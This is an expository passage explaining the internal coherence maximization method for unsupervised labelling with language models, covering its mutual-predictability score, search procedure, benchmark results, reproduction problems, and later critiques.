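Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a score to label a dataset without any correct answers. The state is a set of "true" or "false" labels for claims such as "this solution is correct". Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another. They call this "mutual predictability":

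Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples),

where xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. The claims never change, so the labels are the variables, and each term is the logarithm of one label's full conditional. Mutual predictability is therefore the log pseudo-likelihood of the labels.

The full score is a constant times mutual predictability, minus the number of contradictions. The rules for contradictions are simple. For example, two different answers to a mathematics problem cannot both be right, and response A cannot be better than response B if B is better than A. The constant usually starts at 50, which makes one contradiction no more costly than a 4% drop in the probability of a single label. It isn't surprising that maximising this score alone left many contradictions, so the program also repairs them directly:

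1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick an example, labelled or not, and give it the label that the model finds more probable given the current labels.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent way of labelling the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where the temperature T decreases as the search goes on.

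Step 4 looks like the Metropolis–Hastings rule but leaves out the proposal probabilities. Step 2 always proposes the more probable label, so after a label changes, the program won't propose the old one again unless another label changes. The Metropolis–Hastings rule would reject every such change, because the reverse move has probability zero. ICM searches for a high score and doesn't sample from a distribution based on it.

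If the program accepts only changes that raise the score, it must eventually stop, even if the model's conditionals are incompatible. There are finitely many ways to label a dataset, and the program can never return to a labelling it has left. In the example where A usually copies B and B usually contradicts A, greedy redrawing cycles forever. All four states have the same pseudo-likelihood, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so a program that accepted only improvements in that score would stay where it started.

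This argument depends on a given labelling always getting the same score, which may not happen if the program shuffles the examples in the prompt. It also applies to ICM only once T is close to zero. The published schedule lowers T from 10 to about 1.1 after 2,560 steps and would not reach its minimum of 0.01 in any realistic run. At T = 1.1, the program still accepts about 1% of the changes that lower mutual predictability by 0.1.

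The search can stop at different labellings depending on where it starts. Wen and colleagues found that it often got stuck in a poor labelling when every example started with a random label. It was more robust when only a few examples started with labels, and accuracy dropped moderately even when all of those labels were wrong.

### High scores for unlikely or wrong labels

The resampling loop may not often visit the labelling with the highest mutual predictability, even if the conditionals are compatible. Suppose someone has mayonnaise on both burgers and fries 10% of the time and never on only one. They have ketchup on both 30% of the time, and each of the three other combinations of ketchup and mustard 20% of the time. Either mayonnaise answer makes the other certain, so that pair has a pseudo-likelihood of 1. Ketchup on both is three times as common but has a pseudo-likelihood of only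 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The pseudo-likelihood measures how well the answers support each other and ignores how likely the whole set is. Qiu and colleagues, whose coherence score counts the answers in sequence, call ICM's objective a "bidirectional" variant and relate it to a worry among philosophers that mutual support is circular.

Giving every example the same label can also score very well. Suppose a model ignores the claims and predicts labels in proportion to those in the prompt, like the Pólya urn. With 100 "true" labels, it predicts each one with probability 100/101, and the product of these probabilities is 0.37. If every label is correct and a model predicts each with probability 0.9, the product is 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 14,000 times smaller. Real models partly use the claims, so the problem varies by task. Without the consistency rules, Wen and colleagues saw this collapse almost every time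 on Alpaca, where the model compares two responses to a user's request, but rarely on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

The rules prevent the program from giving every item the same label on some tasks but not on others. On Alpaca, exactly one of "A is better" and "B is better" should be true, so the labels cannot all be the same. On mathematics problems, two different answers cannot both be right, but the program can still call every solution wrong. Reversing every label on Alpaca creates no contradictions, so only mutual predictability can favour the correct labels over the reversed ones.

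A consistent labelling can also follow the wrong concept. Wen and colleagues tested this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing in the prompt revealed this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing.

### How much the score contributes

ICM did well on ordinary benchmarks. The table gives the accuracy of Llama models after training on each set of labels. The reference labels are the benchmark's correct ones, except on Alpaca, where they come from crowdworkers.

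| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to GSM8K problems | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% |

Wen and colleagues also used ICM labels to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained with high-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

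They consider mutual predictability the main reason for this success, but later work casts doubt on that. A researcher supervising follow-up experiments wrote in the comments on the announcement post, *unsupervised elicitation of language models*, that they had become "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, then reported detailed comparisons in which putting examples with random labels in the prompt was enough to recover 53% to 93% of the performance gap between a prompt without examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. The examples seem to help mostly by showing the model what the task is.

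A second method recovered 83% to 100% of the gap. It labels some examples, removes contradictions, uses the results as the prompt for labelling more examples, and does this twice. This is a very short resampling loop with parallel updates and no overall score. The method never calculates mutual predictability, but it may raise it indirectly, since each new label depends on earlier ones.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the correct labels leaked into the TruthfulQA test, because ICM's consistency rule used them to decide which answers had to share a label. If one answer to a question was obviously false, the rule could settle the labels of all the others. The 90.9% accuracy is therefore partly due to information a real user would not have.

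An attempt to reproduce ICM's results with the published code failed, although Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were right. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled all 256 examples. Someone with correct labels could have stopped the search before accuracy fell, but ICM is meant for cases where nobody has them.

### Paying for the score

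A score is useful only if the program can compute it in a practical amount of time. Karan and Du's score takes little computation, since one pass of a left-to-right model gives the probability of a whole text. Mutual predictability needs a separate prediction for every label each time the program considers a change, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of examples. Shrivastava and colleagues report that ICM took hours to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model on four high-end processors. Their short loop labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

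The more serious problem is that a precise target can still be the wrong one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several label-free methods on data where something other than truth stood out. They used the short loop instead of ICM because ICM requires more compute, so their results are only indirect evidence about the ICM score. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. On political statements, the short loop's labels matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the statements' factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy.

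Labels that follow political leaning can be consistent and easy to predict from one another, so a search that scores labels by mutual predictability could keep them. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed in real use, where there are no correct labels to check against.
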